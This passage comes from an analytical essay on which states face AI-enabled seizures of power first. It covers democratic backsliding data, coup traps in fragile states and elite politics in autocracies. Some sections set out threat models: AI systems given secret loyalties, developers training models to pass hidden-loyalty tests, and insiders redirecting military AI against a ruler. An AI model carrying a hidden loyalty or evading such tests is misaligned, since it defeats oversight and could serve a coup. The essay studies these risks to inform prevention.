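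| What counts as failure | Estimated yearly risk for the US | Roughly | Implied risk over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling below Polity's threshold for democracy | 0.04% | 1 in 2,500 | 0.8% |
| Falling below V-Dem's threshold for electoral democracy | 0.07% | 1 in 1,400 | 1.4% |
| Losing Freedom House's "free" rating | 0.6% | 1 in 170 | 11% |
| Ceasing to be an electoral democracy in the Lexical Index | 0.00002% | 1 in 5 million | 0.0004% |

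The highest estimate is 30,000 times the lowest, and Treisman warns readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously. He uses them mainly to compare countries. On the Polity measure, Germany in 1932 was 115 times as likely to lose its democracy as the United States was in 2018, and Chile in 1972, the year before its coup, was 234 times as likely. The American economy would have to shrink by about 62 percent in a year for the United States to face the same risk as Chile, which was still only about 11 percent.

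Davidson's estimate of the risk of an AI-enabled coup works out to about 0.5 percent a year if spread over twenty years, which is more than ten times Treisman's Polity figure. It is close to Treisman's Freedom House figure, but a country can lose its "free" rating without anyone seizing power.

Treisman's estimates are low because, leaving aside foreign occupations, no democracy in his data had failed with an income above about $26,000 per person or after lasting more than 52 years. The United States had an income of about $55,000 per person in 2018 and, by Polity's count, had been a democracy for 218 years.

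Brownlee and Miao (2022) found the same pattern in *Why Democracies Survive*, a study of 235 periods of democracy between 1920 and 2019. They measured income per person, excluding proceeds from oil and similar resources. A democracy with an income of $1,000 had slightly more than a one in three chance of lasting another twenty years. The chance was 75 percent at $10,000 and 97 percent at $20,000.

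This evidence is better for ranking countries by risk than for measuring the risk in the safest ones. Treisman's models, fitted to data up to 2017, identified many of the democracies that failed over the next three years. His lists of the twenty most at risk included four of the seven electoral democracies and all four of the liberal democracies that V-Dem recorded as failing in 2019 and 2020. But no democracy like the United States has ever failed, so its risk has to be extrapolated from poorer and younger democracies. If, for illustration, twenty rich, old democracies had each gone fifty years without a failure, those 1,000 country-years would still be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a yearly risk as high as 0.3 percent, more than seven times the Polity estimate.

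The evidence on national income has also changed. In 1997, the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi wrote that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Brownlee and Miao point out that Turkey, where Recep Tayyip Erdoğan gradually took control, was about 70 percent richer than that. Hungary was richer still when it stopped qualifying as a democracy on some measures in 2018. Both were executive takeovers. Democracies above Argentina's 1975 income level still appeared safe from military coups, but not always from elected leaders who removed the checks on their own power.

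Treisman says his forecasts hold only if the same causes continue to operate as in the past, which people who worry about loyal AI systems doubt.

### Decline without collapse

Scholars of democratic backsliding, in which an elected government weakens democratic institutions, object that waiting for a breakdown means noticing the danger too late. A leader can neutralise the legislature while elections continue, and a measure with a threshold won't register the decline until the country crosses it. In *Democratic Decline in the United States*, Kaufman and Haggard compared the United States with Venezuela, Turkey and Hungary and found striking parallels in polarisation and in how leaders exploited elected office. They thought American institutions might prevent outright autocracy but still leave democracy diminished.

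The newest data make this reply stronger than it was when Treisman wrote. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, the country's largest one-year drop in data that begin in 1789. V-Dem reclassified the United States as an electoral democracy, a category with real elections but weaker checks on the government. According to the report, Viktor Orbán took more than four years to do as much damage in Hungary, and Erdoğan took about a decade in Turkey.

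The score for how far the legislature constrains the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest in more than a century, while the score for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Nord and colleagues attribute the decline to the president concentrating power and Congress giving up much of its own, neither of which required AI. The scores for elections barely changed, but V-Dem updates these only in election years. The 2025 election scores therefore rest on the 2024 vote, which the report calls free and fair, and do not cover the midterms of November 2026.

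The United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy on V-Dem's stricter standard, breaking both of the records that reassured Treisman. When he wrote, the richest country to lose that status was Poland, at $25,000 per person, and the longest-standing liberal democracy to lose it was Portugal, after 44 years. The United States had more than twice Poland's income per person and had held the status for more than fifty years. It remains a democracy on V-Dem's broader standard, so this is evidence that a rich, old democracy can lose important checks quickly, but not that it can collapse.

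Other ratings also fell, but by much less. According to Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy*, V-Dem's score fell by 24 percent in 2025, while Freedom House's fell from 84 to 81 out of 100 and the Economist Intelligence Unit's fell from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10. *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* (Schmitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA also found American democracy at its lowest level in fifty years of measurement.

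Polity's ratings are the most pessimistic. It stopped counting the United States as a democracy in 2020, and in January 2025 it placed the country "at the cusp of autocracy", according to Pew Research Center. Treisman argued that the 2020 decision broke Polity's own rules, though he accepted that it might be correct, in which case a very rare event had happened. Polity has lacked steady funding and no longer publishes yearly updates, which makes its 2025 rating harder to compare with the others.

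All these ratings depend on expert judgement. V-Dem draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other specialists. If they become stricter over time, or read alarming news about a country, they may lower its score by more than its institutions have changed. *Global Challenges to Democracy*, by scholars of backsliding, acknowledges this concern about shifting standards. As an example, Treisman cites a different V-Dem measure, which rated the United States in 2020 as more politically polarised than Germany in 1932 or Rwanda in 1994, the year of the genocide. In *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety* (2024), he suggests that people overrate the danger of democratic collapse partly because vivid stories of it are easy to imagine.

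Such bias could explain part of a gradual decline across many countries. It is a less convincing explanation for a one-year drop of 0.18 in one country, especially since the same experts recorded a large fall for Congress and a small one for the courts. However, the ratings differ too widely for anyone to say precisely how much American democracy weakened.

In recent decades, a decline of this kind has not usually ended in dictatorship. Brownlee and Miao found 30 democracies that declined substantially between 2000 and 2019, of which 22 avoided a breakdown. They also cite an earlier study of the years since 1900, which found that more than two-thirds of declining democracies eventually broke down. The longer period gives slow failures time to appear, while a count that stops in 2019 misses any country that failed later. But the longer period also includes the 1920s and 1930s, which were unusually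 dangerous for democracies.

Old democracies also differ from one another. According to figures collected by Pew Research Center, V-Dem's score for Italy fell from 0.79 to 0.64 between 2015 and 2025, and Britain's fell from 0.79 to 0.69. The scores for Canada, France and Japan hardly moved. Treating old democracies as one safe group hides that the United States, which has the strongest AI companies, now has the lowest score in the G7.

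### Which protections AI could weaken

A democracy's age and wealth are proxies for other conditions that stop a seizure of power, not protections in themselves. AI would affect some of these conditions more than others. The last column below is a judgement, since no one has yet measured AI's effect on any of them.

| Protection | Evidence that it works | Could AI weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' expectation that others will stay loyal | Fits the rarity of coups in old democracies | Yes, if machines replace soldiers |
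| A professional military committed to democracy | Some, mainly from Latin America | Yes, if machines replace soldiers |
| Courts and legislatures | They have obstructed many leaders, but can weaken quickly | Partly, by replacing the officials who carry out their decisions |
| Wealth | The strongest statistical evidence | Possibly, over a long period |
| Electoral legitimacy and party competition | Good for competition, thin for public support | Somewhat, by reducing the number of allies a leader needs |
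| Federalism | Disputed | A little, mainly if states share the same systems |

The evidence on armies comes from Scott Mainwaring and Aníbal Pérez-Liñán's study of political elites in twenty Latin American countries between 1945 and 2005. They found that democracies were more likely to fail where powerful groups did not value democracy. Treisman reran the analysis and found that the result depended on Argentina and Uruguay. Before each of the five breakdowns there, the armed forces had held radical views and preferred dictatorship, and four of the five ended in a coup. He concludes that bad behaviour by Western politicians is a weaker warning sign as long as Western armies stay out of politics.

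Autonomous weapons could remove this protection even if officers remain committed to democracy. That commitment restrains a president only if the president needs the officers' help, as in Brazil in 2022–2023, when officers refused to support the plot, or in South Korea in 2024, when soldiers held back. Likewise, the expectations that keep soldiers loyal restrain a president only if the president needs soldiers. Until armies depend on autonomous weapons, AI leaves both protections largely in place.

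Courts and legislatures depend on officials to carry out their decisions. If software ran a ministry's programme, a court order to stop it would work only if the software's designers had made it follow the courts. AI could also help a government avoid a ruling without defying it. When the US Supreme Court restricted President Trump's tariffs in February 2026, he imposed a new 10 percent tariff under a different law, as Nord and colleagues report. A government with very capable AI lawyers could find such alternatives faster and more often. Its opponents could use similar AI to challenge them, so the government would have an advantage only if it had better access to AI.

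Wealth protects democracy for several possible reasons. Treisman summarises research suggesting that educated and well-connected citizens can watch their leaders more closely and are harder to control. Governments that depend on taxes also have to bargain with taxpayers, while a ruler with oil revenue can buy support or pay for repression. Both explanations assume that the wealth comes from a population whose work the government needs. If AI systems produced most of a country's income and a few companies or the state owned them, the country could come to resemble an oil state, and its high income would be weak evidence that its democracy was safe. This would require far more automation than replacing some soldiers or civil servants, so it is a weaker reason to expect an early seizure of power.

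Elections protect democracy partly by giving rivals an organised base. Brownlee and Miao argue that a leader who wants to rule indefinitely has to defeat both opposing parties and former supporters who will not accept a dictator. Such a leader therefore needs a large coalition. AI could do some of that coalition's work, such as campaigning, administration and surveillance, but the rival parties and their voters would remain. The leader would have to rig or cancel elections openly enough to provoke them, or persuade enough voters to keep winning.

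Public support for democracy seems to have little effect on whether liberal democracies decline. Christopher Claassen combined answers to 52 survey questions from many countries and found that democracy tends to decline after public support for it falls. But when Treisman separated the countries by type, the effect was close to zero among liberal democracies. In Poland, Hungary, Spain and the United States, support tended to rise as the quality of democracy fell. AI propaganda that made citizens of such countries more cynical about democracy might therefore help a takeover less than propaganda that won votes for a particular leader.

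Federalism divides power among governments that a president does not appoint. In the United States, the states run elections and have their own police, so a plotter could not take control of everything by capturing one federal system. *Prospects for Democratic Breakdown in the United States* describes a weakness in this arrangement, which is that recent laws in some states make it easier for legislators to overturn a popular vote. AI would not change the legal division of power, but it could make that division less useful if many states bought their policing or election software from the same supplier, because a secret loyalty in one product would then affect all of them.

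Researchers do not know how much each of these protections contributes to democratic stability, an uncertainty Treisman calls "itself disturbing". Svolik (2008), in *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation*, distinguished democracies that survive because they are consolidated from those that survive only because of favorable circumstances. In his data, economic development, the type of executive and the type of dictatorship that preceded the democracy affected whether it consolidated, while recessions determined when unconsolidated democracies fell.

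Old democracies may be safe because their citizens and officials will not tolerate any seizure of power. If so, AI would threaten these democracies only by making those people unnecessary or easy to defeat. Old democracies may also have been safe because seizing a large, rich state took too many people. We cannot tell from history how much of their safety came from each.

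## The case that fragile states face the risk first

Seizing power in a fragile state has seldom required many people. On 7 December 2025, soldiers in Benin took over the state broadcaster and announced that they had removed the president. *Benin's armed forces foil coup attempt* (Hougland, 2025) reports that loyal forces regained control within hours and arrested about a dozen plotters. Similar attempts in Burkina Faso and Niger had recently succeeded.

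Some people expect AI to assist seizures of power first in fragile states. Because the obstacles there are low, a convincing fake video, some help with planning or a few cheap drones might be enough to make a coup succeed that would otherwise fail. Plotters would not need robot soldiers or military software secretly built to obey them.

Small advantages could matter more in these states, according to the formula that Gassebner and colleagues use for the value of a coup attempt. Suppose that success is worth 10 to a plotter, failure is worth -10, and doing nothing is worth 0. An attempt is then worth making once its chance of success passes 50 percent. If AI adds four percentage points to that chance, a colonel in a fragile state might go from 48 to 52 percent and decide to act. A general in an old democracy might go from 2 to 6 percent, which triples his chances but still leaves him much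 better off doing nothing.

*State Fragility*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2025), defines a system as fragile if doubling a negative shock more than doubles the damage. It illustrates the idea with machine-learning models of coup risk. On this definition, the same shock from AI would do more harm in a fragile state than in a stable one.

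In May 2026, a reader commenting on an online essay about Claude Mythos and coups suggested that the countries most at risk have weak state capacity, weak civilian control of the military, and digital infrastructure that depends on a few critical systems, possibly foreign ones. The reader offered this as an intuition, without data, and could not say which countries fit. The first two markers are familiar from research on ordinary coups, so only the third is new. A country with few digital systems may still depend heavily on them if, for example, one mobile network carries most payments and official messages. Nobody has tested whether the three markers together predict coups.

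### The coup trap

In a coup trap, each coup makes the next more likely, partly by damaging the economy and institutions. If such traps exist, one successful AI-assisted coup could affect a country long after the plotters took power.

The classic statistical evidence comes from Londregan and Poole's *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990), which covers 121 countries between 1950 and 1982. Londregan and Poole modelled coups and income jointly because a coup might make a country poorer, and a study that took income as given could mistake that effect for a cause of coups. In outline, one part of such a model explains the chance of a coup by income and past coups, while the other explains income growth and allows coups to affect it.

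"Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power" found that coups were much more likely in poor countries, and that a past coup raised the chance of another even after accounting for income. It found little evidence that coups slowed growth, so in its results the trap worked mainly through politics rather than the economy.

One coup could make another more likely through several political mechanisms. Singh's theory suggests that officers who have recently watched their colleagues abandon a government have less reason to expect those colleagues to defend the next one. In allAfrica's *Military Coups Promise Change* (2026), the economist John Mukum Mbaku describes ethnic stacking, in which military rulers fill the top security posts with officers from their own ethnic group. The excluded groups may then turn to violence to protect themselves.

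Military rulers can also lose the support of the army that put them in power. The coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou argues in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that juntas in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, promised to defeat jihadist insurgents and have struggled to do so. Junior officers suffer the losses in the fighting but have little say in how the generals run it. Ben Hammou attributes Niger's failed coup of August 2026 to these conditions.

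An example with invented figures shows how much a trap could matter. Suppose a country's yearly risk of a coup is 2 percent if it has not had one recently and 12 percent if it has. Its chance of at least one coup in the next five years is then about 10 percent (1 − 0.98⁵) without a recent coup and about 47 percent (1 − 0.88⁵) with one. The second figure assumes that the yearly risk stays at 12 percent. If it fell by two points each year, the five-year chance would be about 34 percent.

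AI would add more to the risk in a country already in the coup trap. If it raised the yearly risk by a quarter in both countries, from 2 to 2.5 percent in the calmer one and from 12 to 15 percent in the other, the five-year risk would rise from 10 to 12 percent in the calmer country and from 47 to 56 percent in the other.

It is hard to tell whether coups cause later coups, because some countries may simply be prone to them. Suppose that half the countries in a region always have a yearly risk of 12 percent, because their armies are divided, that the other half always have a risk of 2 percent, and that coups have no effect on later ones. Six out of seven countries that had a coup last year would still come from the divided half, so their average risk this year would be 10.6 percent. The average among countries that had no coup last year would be 6.7 percent. A researcher who could not observe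 the divisions in the armies might wrongly conclude that coups cause later coups.

Real countries probably have some of both problems. *The Coup Trap* (Brosio, 2025), a short review of the research, describes how conditions such as a lack of economic development keep a country's risk high until they change, while each coup adds to that risk. If coups cause more coups, one that succeeds with AI's help could start a series. But if lasting weaknesses explain the pattern, it would be one more coup in a country that would probably have had others anyway.

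### The economic link

More recent evidence suggests that coups do damage the economy, which would supply a link in the loop that Londregan and Poole could not find. In *Political Fragility*, another IMF working paper, Aya and Tucker (2026) combined Powell and Thyne's list of coups with economic data from 1970 to 2023. The economy shrank in 32 percent of the country-years with a coup or an attempt, compared with 16 percent of the rest.

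Countries that have coups differ from others in many ways, so this comparison alone could mislead. Average life expectancy, for example, was 56 years in the coup cases and 67 in the others. Aya and Tucker therefore used entropy balancing, which gives more weight to the coup-free cases that most resemble the coup cases. After the reweighting, average life expectancy in the comparison group was 57, and the two groups were also similar in trade, population growth, income from natural resources and number of recent coups. They estimated that a coup or an attempt reduced growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year, with a cumulative loss of about five points over five years.

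The method can balance only what the researchers measured. If a sudden crisis caused both a coup and a slump in the same year, some of the slump would still look like an effect of the coup. Growth was already weak in the year before a coup, at 2.7 percent on average, compared with 4.0 percent in calmer years in the same countries. Aya and Tucker adjusted for the previous year's growth, but this would not capture a crisis that began a month before the coup.

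Foreign governments also cause part of the damage. In the year of a coup, growth was 1.4 points lower without financial sanctions and 4.3 points lower with them. If governments punished coups less often during the Cold War, this may help explain why Londregan and Poole found so little economic damage in earlier decades. However, the two studies also used different methods.

Even if the IMF estimate is right, lost income can explain only a small part of the trap. A five percent loss would cut an income of $1,000 per person by $50, far less than the income gap between countries that have coups and countries that don't. Slow growth may matter more, since Gassebner and colleagues linked it to coups. Mbaku adds that coups make laws and courts less predictable, which discourages the investment needed for recovery.

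### Coups since 2020

ISS Africa's *Tackling democratic subversions is the pathway to preventing coups in Africa* lists eleven successful coups in nine African countries since 2020. Myanmar's coup in February 2021 brings the total to twelve. The last column below covers both successful coups and open attempts that failed.

| Country and date | What happened | Coup or attempt in the previous five years? |
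|---|---|---|
| Mali, August 2020 | Soldiers seized the president and prime minister | No |
| Myanmar, February 2021 | The army removed the elected civilian government | No |
| Chad, April 2021 | The army installed the son of the president, who had just died | No |
| Mali, May 2021 | The leader of the 2020 coup removed the interim president | Yes |
| Guinea, September 2021 | A colonel removed the president | No |
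| Sudan, October 2021 | The army arrested the prime minister and other officials | Yes |
| Burkina Faso, January 2022 | A lieutenant colonel removed the president | No |
| Burkina Faso, September 2022 | A captain removed the lieutenant colonel | Yes |
| Niger, July 2023 | The commander of the presidential guard removed the president | Yes |
| Gabon, August 2023 | The presidential guard cancelled an election and removed the president | Yes |
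| Madagascar, October 2025 | An army unit joined protesters and took power | No |
| Guinea-Bissau, November 2025 | Officers detained the president before the election results came out | Yes |

Half of these coups followed another coup or attempt within five years. At the worldwide average rate since 1950, about 4 percent a year, fewer than one country in five would have had an attempt in a given five-year period. This pattern is consistent with the coup trap, in which one coup makes another more likely, but it is equally consistent with the simpler explanation that these states stayed weak.

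Failed attempts are harder to count, because governments sometimes announce plots that outsiders cannot verify. At least seven were open attempts: in Niger and Sudan in 2021, Guinea-Bissau in 2022, Sierra Leone in 2023, Bolivia in 2024, Benin in 2025 and Niger again in 2026. Together with the successful coups, these make at least nineteen since 2020. The total may change, since Powell added the latest attempt in Niger only provisionally and expects to revise the whole dataset substantially. Broader definitions give much larger numbers. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 events since 1945, including 281 conspiracies, which Powell and Thyne leave out.

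Two of the twelve successful coups don't quite fit the usual definition. In Chad, rebels had just killed the president, so there was no sitting president to remove. In Guinea-Bissau, according to ISS Africa, President Umaro Sissoco Embaló allegedly arranged his own overthrow to keep the opposition from taking office. CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, calls it a "ceremonial coup". If the allegation is true, the event was more like an executive takeover than a coup.

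The countries share several problems. The United Nations Development Programme's *Beyond Coup Events* (2026) finds that weak institutions, poverty and falling trust in the courts were behind the coups in both Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. On its ten-point scale, public trust in Madagascar's judiciary scored 0.081, the lowest in Africa. Many leaders had also weakened the rules for removing them peacefully. ISS Africa reports that a third of African countries removed or reset presidential term limits between 2000 and 2023, and it attributes most of the recent coups to anger over flawed elections and similar abuses. In Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, long insurgencies added to the discontent.

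The immediate triggers varied. In Madagascar, power and water cuts led to mass protests by young people. On 11 October 2025, soldiers from an army personnel and administration unit sided with the protesters, and within a week a colonel was interim president. Guinea-Bissau had no comparable uprising, but its politicians had been disputing an election and the end date of the president's term. The country had appointed twelve prime ministers in ten years.

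### No documented use of AI

There is no documented case of plotters using AI to plan or carry out any of these coups or attempts. The closest examples are propaganda, most of which appeared after the event. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, includes a report of deepfakes used to urge people in Burkina Faso to support Captain Ibrahim Traoré shortly after his coup of September 2022. By 2025, he was the hero of AI-generated songs and videos featuring imitations of real celebrities. Some of the songs had millions of views, according to New Lines Magazine. None of this material helped Traoré seize power, though such propaganda may help a ruler keep it.

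Benin is a closer case, because the propaganda appeared during the coup attempt. In allAfrica's *How a Disinformation Network Is Destabilising the Alliance of Sahel States*, the journalist Harouna Drabo describes "massive disinformation" about President Patrice Talon from accounts that supported the neighbouring military governments. This is not evidence that AI was used, since people can write and share false posts without it.

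Criminal investigations also point to conventional methods. The US Department of Justice accuses defendants in an armed attack in the Democratic Republic of Congo of seeking drones, explosives, firearms and equipment to jam communications. Atlantic Post reports that Nigerian prosecutors are relying on phones, hotel and bank records, and witnesses in their case about an alleged plot against President Bola Tinubu.

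This absence of evidence is informative but not conclusive. Four of the twelve successful coups happened after chatbots became widely available in late 2022, so plotters could have used them. A colonel who asked a chatbot for advice would have good reason to hide it. But if AI had done work that normally takes many people, some participant or investigator would probably have mentioned it.

### What AI could add

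Of the ways AI could contribute to a coup, spreading false signals about who is winning fits Singh's theory best. In December 2025, an AI-generated news report falsely announced that a colonel had overthrown President Emmanuel Macron of France. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Falsely Claims Coup in France, Causes International Alarm* (2025) puts the number of views at 13 million. Macron said that a worried African president had contacted him about it, according to Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French ‘coup’*.

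The head of state whom the video fooled was far from Paris and had no decision to make. An officer in a capital during a coup can phone other officers or look outside. He also has to judge what his colleagues will do, and a national broadcast helps because each officer can assume the others have heard it. A clip on social media helps less, since an officer who believes it may not know whether anyone else does.

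False signals don't need AI either. DUBAWA's *Ivory Coast on fire* describes how people used old and unrelated videos to spread rumours of a coup in Côte d'Ivoire in May 2025. There was no coup, and spreading a rumour to millions of people does not produce soldiers willing to act on it. AI could make a false report more specific, for instance by showing a well-known general changing sides. But once soldiers learn that anyone can make such a video, they may also doubt a genuine one, whether from the plotters or the government.

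Fakes can also help rulers, because a government could use an invented plot as an excuse to arrest its rivals. In June 2025, an AI-generated video showed a supposed military attaché describing an offer of €500,000 to assassinate Traoré. DUBAWA, a West African fact-checking organisation, found the story to be false.

Planning help might matter most to junior officers, who do not have a general's staff. Its main value could be secrecy, because anyone who joins a plot might report it, and AI that did some of the work would let plotters recruit fewer people. If each recruit had an independent 3 percent chance of informing, a plot with twenty recruits would have a 46 percent chance of exposure, and a plot with ten would have a 26 percent chance. However, advice alone would not replace the soldiers who have to act. AI is also unlikely to have the information plotters need most, which is whom officers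 would obey in a crisis, because officers seldom write this down.

Cheap drones could give a small group more force than its numbers suggest, especially if AI reduced the need for trained pilots. But rulers have them too. Burkina Faso's government said that the plotters it stopped in January 2026 had planned to kill Traoré and then disable the army's drone base (TRT Afrika, 2026). If that account is accurate, the plotters saw the drones mainly as a threat. Drones can destroy a building, but they can't occupy it or persuade a garrison to stay in its barracks.

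### Why AI may change little

The main objection to putting fragile states first is that AI has little human cooperation to replace there. Suppose a coup needs 300 soldiers to act and 5,000 others to stand aside. AI that did the work of 30 soldiers would reduce the active group by a tenth, but the plotters would still depend on the 5,000. AI that could overcome their resistance would be far more advanced than the modest tools assumed in the case for putting fragile states first. Most coups in fragile states that involved AI would therefore be ordinary coups with some technical help.

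Low automation strengthens the objection. A state that runs on paper files and soldiers with rifles has few AI systems for a plotter to capture, so singular and secret loyalty pose little danger there. Exclusive access is also less likely, because the government, its opponents and the army can mostly obtain the same commercial models or open-weight models (whose published parameters let anyone with enough computing power run them). Concentrated digital infrastructure, which the reader suggested, is a possible exception, but only where disrupting a few systems would stop the government from functioning.

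Those who worry about fragile states can accept most of this and still argue that small effects matter, because coup attempts are frequent there and state failure does great harm. If AI raised the success rate of coup attempts from 50 to 55 percent, it would add one successful coup for every twenty attempts. UNDP reports that the war following Sudan's 2021 coup has displaced more than 15 million people.

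Researchers would struggle to detect such a change. They would need about 1,560 coup attempts from before it and as many from after it to have an 80 percent chance of finding a rise in the success rate from 50 to 55 percent at the usual level of statistical significance. Powell and Thyne have recorded only 491 attempts since 1950. Evidence that AI has made a difference will have to come from individual cases, through seized phones, court testimony and the accounts of soldiers who changed sides.

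## The case that single-party autocracies face the risk first

A ruler who already controls the courts, the press and the legislature has less left to seize than an elected president does. This is why Tom Davidson rates the risk of an executive takeover in China and Russia as high. He told AXRP that their leaders could use the power they already have to install loyal AI systems throughout the rest of the state, though in China the result might look like mere entrenchment. Preventing this sometimes seemed "a bit hopeless" to him, and his main hope was that other powerful people in those countries would notice the danger early and outmanoeuvre the leader.

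Davidson was describing what could happen "in the fullness of time", not which country would come first, and he still considers the United States the most important case.

Russia is not strictly a single-party autocracy. Several parties sit in its parliament, and Vladimir Putin and the security services hold more power than the ruling party, United Russia. This matters because the senior members of a strong ruling party can, at least in principle, remove their leader. In China, the leader's own party is the main check that AI could help him escape.

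### Why a dictator needs allies

Dictators who are forced out usually lose power to people who work for them. Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* covers 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. In the 303 cases he could classify, regime insiders removed 205 leaders, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. AI surveillance might help a ruler contain protests, but insiders have been the greater danger.

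These figures cover every kind of dictatorship, including military juntas, and leave out leaders who died in office or handed over power under the rules. They show who is most dangerous to a dictator, but not how often the leader of a ruling party is forced out.

Svolik's explanation is that a dictator cannot govern without generals, party bosses and other allies, so he promises them a share of power. No independent court can enforce that promise, and the allies can deter him from breaking it only by credibly threatening to remove him. The threat is often weak, because a rebellion might fail and because elite politics is secretive. When the ruler replaces a general, his allies may not know whether he is grabbing power or just filling a vacancy. Most such changes may well be innocent, since Baturo and Olar describe elite politics in autocracies as often "quite mundane and non-violent".

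An example with invented numbers shows how secrecy helps the ruler. Suppose an ally's position is worth 10 to him while the ruler shares power and 4 if the ruler takes power from him. A successful rebellion preserves the full 10, and a failed one leaves him with nothing. If he is certain that the ruler is grabbing power, he gains by rebelling when the chance of success is above 40 percent. If he sees only a 50 percent chance of a power grab, doing nothing is worth 7 on average, so the chance of success must be above 70 percent. A ruler whose allies would have a 60 percent chance of removing him can therefore grab power without provoking a rebellion if they think a grab is only as likely as not.

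Each time a dictator succeeds in taking more power, his allies find it harder to rebel. Svolik calls a regime a contested autocracy while the allies can still threaten the ruler, and an established autocracy once they no longer can. Stalin and Mao became established autocrats. Svolik expects few dictators to do so, but those who do are seldom removed by their inner circle. Stalin died after a stroke, a foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein, and an uprising removed Muammar Gaddafi.

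Party institutions can make a power grab easier to see, but that achieves little if nobody can punish it. From the 1990s, China's leaders met regularly, followed formal rules of consultation and held the top government posts for no more than two five-year terms. Svolik thinks these rules worked under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao because each led one of two evenly balanced coalitions. Party rules had failed to restrain Mao and Deng Xiaoping, whom no colleague could match in power.

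Xi Jinping's rule fits that warning. China abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, and observers widely expect Xi to secure a fourth term as party leader in 2027, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

### Why ruling parties last

Single-party regimes have still tended to outlast other dictatorships. Barbara Geddes, who has studied this difference since the 1990s, argues that officers in a military regime care about keeping the army united and can return to the barracks with their careers intact, so a serious split often persuades them to give up power. Party politicians have no such careers to return to, and all their factions lose if the party loses office, so they usually prefer to share power. A personal ruler's followers also want to stay in office, but their regime depends on one man and often does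 not survive him.

A party also makes a leader's promises more believable. Beatriz Magaloni's *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* (2008) uses a simple game to show why sharing power is harder than theories based on immediate payments imply. A dictator can pay his supporters today, but they cannot be sure he will pay them next year. If the party controls promotions, ambitious members have a better reason to wait their turn.

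The evidence on coups supports the same conclusion. Zhu estimated the chances of a coup attempt and of its success together, reasoning that plotters act when they expect to win. He found that coups were a higher risk under military and personal rulers than under dominant parties. Mexico, where one party governed for most of the twentieth century, had no coups between 1917 and 2000.

This record is a good reason to doubt that single-party autocracies will be early victims of ordinary coups. It is weaker evidence against a takeover by the leader, because the party protects its members from him only while he needs them.

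### A ruler without allies

Allies can bargain with a ruler because they supply what he lacks, most importantly force. Svolik points out that this creates a hazard, because the soldiers a regime needs to suppress its opponents can also turn on the regime. In Romania in December 1989, the army stopped using force against protesters, and Nicolae Ceauşescu was under arrest within three days. Machines that obeyed the ruler would deprive generals of this power.

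Such machines would have to obey the leader personally, not the party. He would need reliable forces around his home, his office and the capital, but would not have to automate the whole army. He would also need enough software or obedient officials to keep the country running after dismissing the people who used to run it. Exclusive access to frontier AI might help him plan this, but he could manage without it if he controlled what the army bought.

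The ruler would be in most danger during the transition, when the machines were arriving but the generals still had troops. Allies who expect to lose their power have a reason to strike first. Zhu gives the example of Idi Amin, who overthrew President Obote of Uganda in 1971 while Obote was trying to remove him from command.

In the example above, suppose that automating the leader's guard would cut the chance of a successful rebellion from 60 to 30 percent. An ally who was sure of the leader's intentions would rebel now, because the odds would be too low next year. An ally who thought the programme was probably ordinary modernisation would wait, and would learn otherwise too late. AI could make such mistakes more common, because a committee can count the generals a leader has replaced but may be unable to check whose orders the software will follow in a crisis.

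### An insider who controls the machines

A ruler who replaces his guards with machines comes to depend on the people who build and maintain them. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that officials who buy military AI and set up its software would be better placed to redirect it than the admirals who command it. One of those officials, or a security chief who supervised them, could turn the AI against the ruler by giving it a secret loyalty.

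This kind of seizure would be a coup, and it would be hard to carry out. The ruler would have to rely on one system for something vital, such as his protection or his communications, with no independent backup. The insider would have to alter that system without being discovered. Davidson thinks that people who train an AI system could teach it to pass the tests for hidden loyalties if they had access to those tests. This is one reason he wants developers to keep the training and testing teams separate.

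Even then, the insider would only have disarmed the ruler. A little-known official has neither a leader's title nor a country used to obeying him. Unless the hidden loyalty extended to most of the armed forces, he would need senior party figures to endorse him quickly, before soldiers began to expect someone else to win.

### Who decided four earlier struggles

Communist leaders have removed one another several times with the help of very few people. The table covers four such struggles. Its last column is a judgement about AI far more capable and trusted than any that governments used at the time of writing.

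| Struggle | What happened | Whose choices decided it | Could AI replace them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavrenty Beria, June 1953 | Soviet leaders had the security chief arrested at a meeting, months after Stalin's death | A few senior army officers | Yes, if machines guarded the building |
| Nikita Khrushchev, October 1964 | Colleagues led by Leonid Brezhnev forced him to retire | The head of the KGB (the security police) and the party's Central Committee | The KGB's part, but not the committee's endorsement |
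| The Gang of Four, October 1976 | Chinese leaders arrested Mao's widow and three allies, weeks after his death | The commander of the leaders' bodyguard | Yes, for the arrests |
| Moscow, August 1991 | Senior officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev but failed to keep power | Officers who would not storm the parliament | Yes, if the machines obeyed the plotters |

Only the struggles of 1964 and 1991 targeted the sitting leader, so the arrests of Beria and the Gang of Four were not coups. Those arrests can still show who holds power when leaders fight each other.

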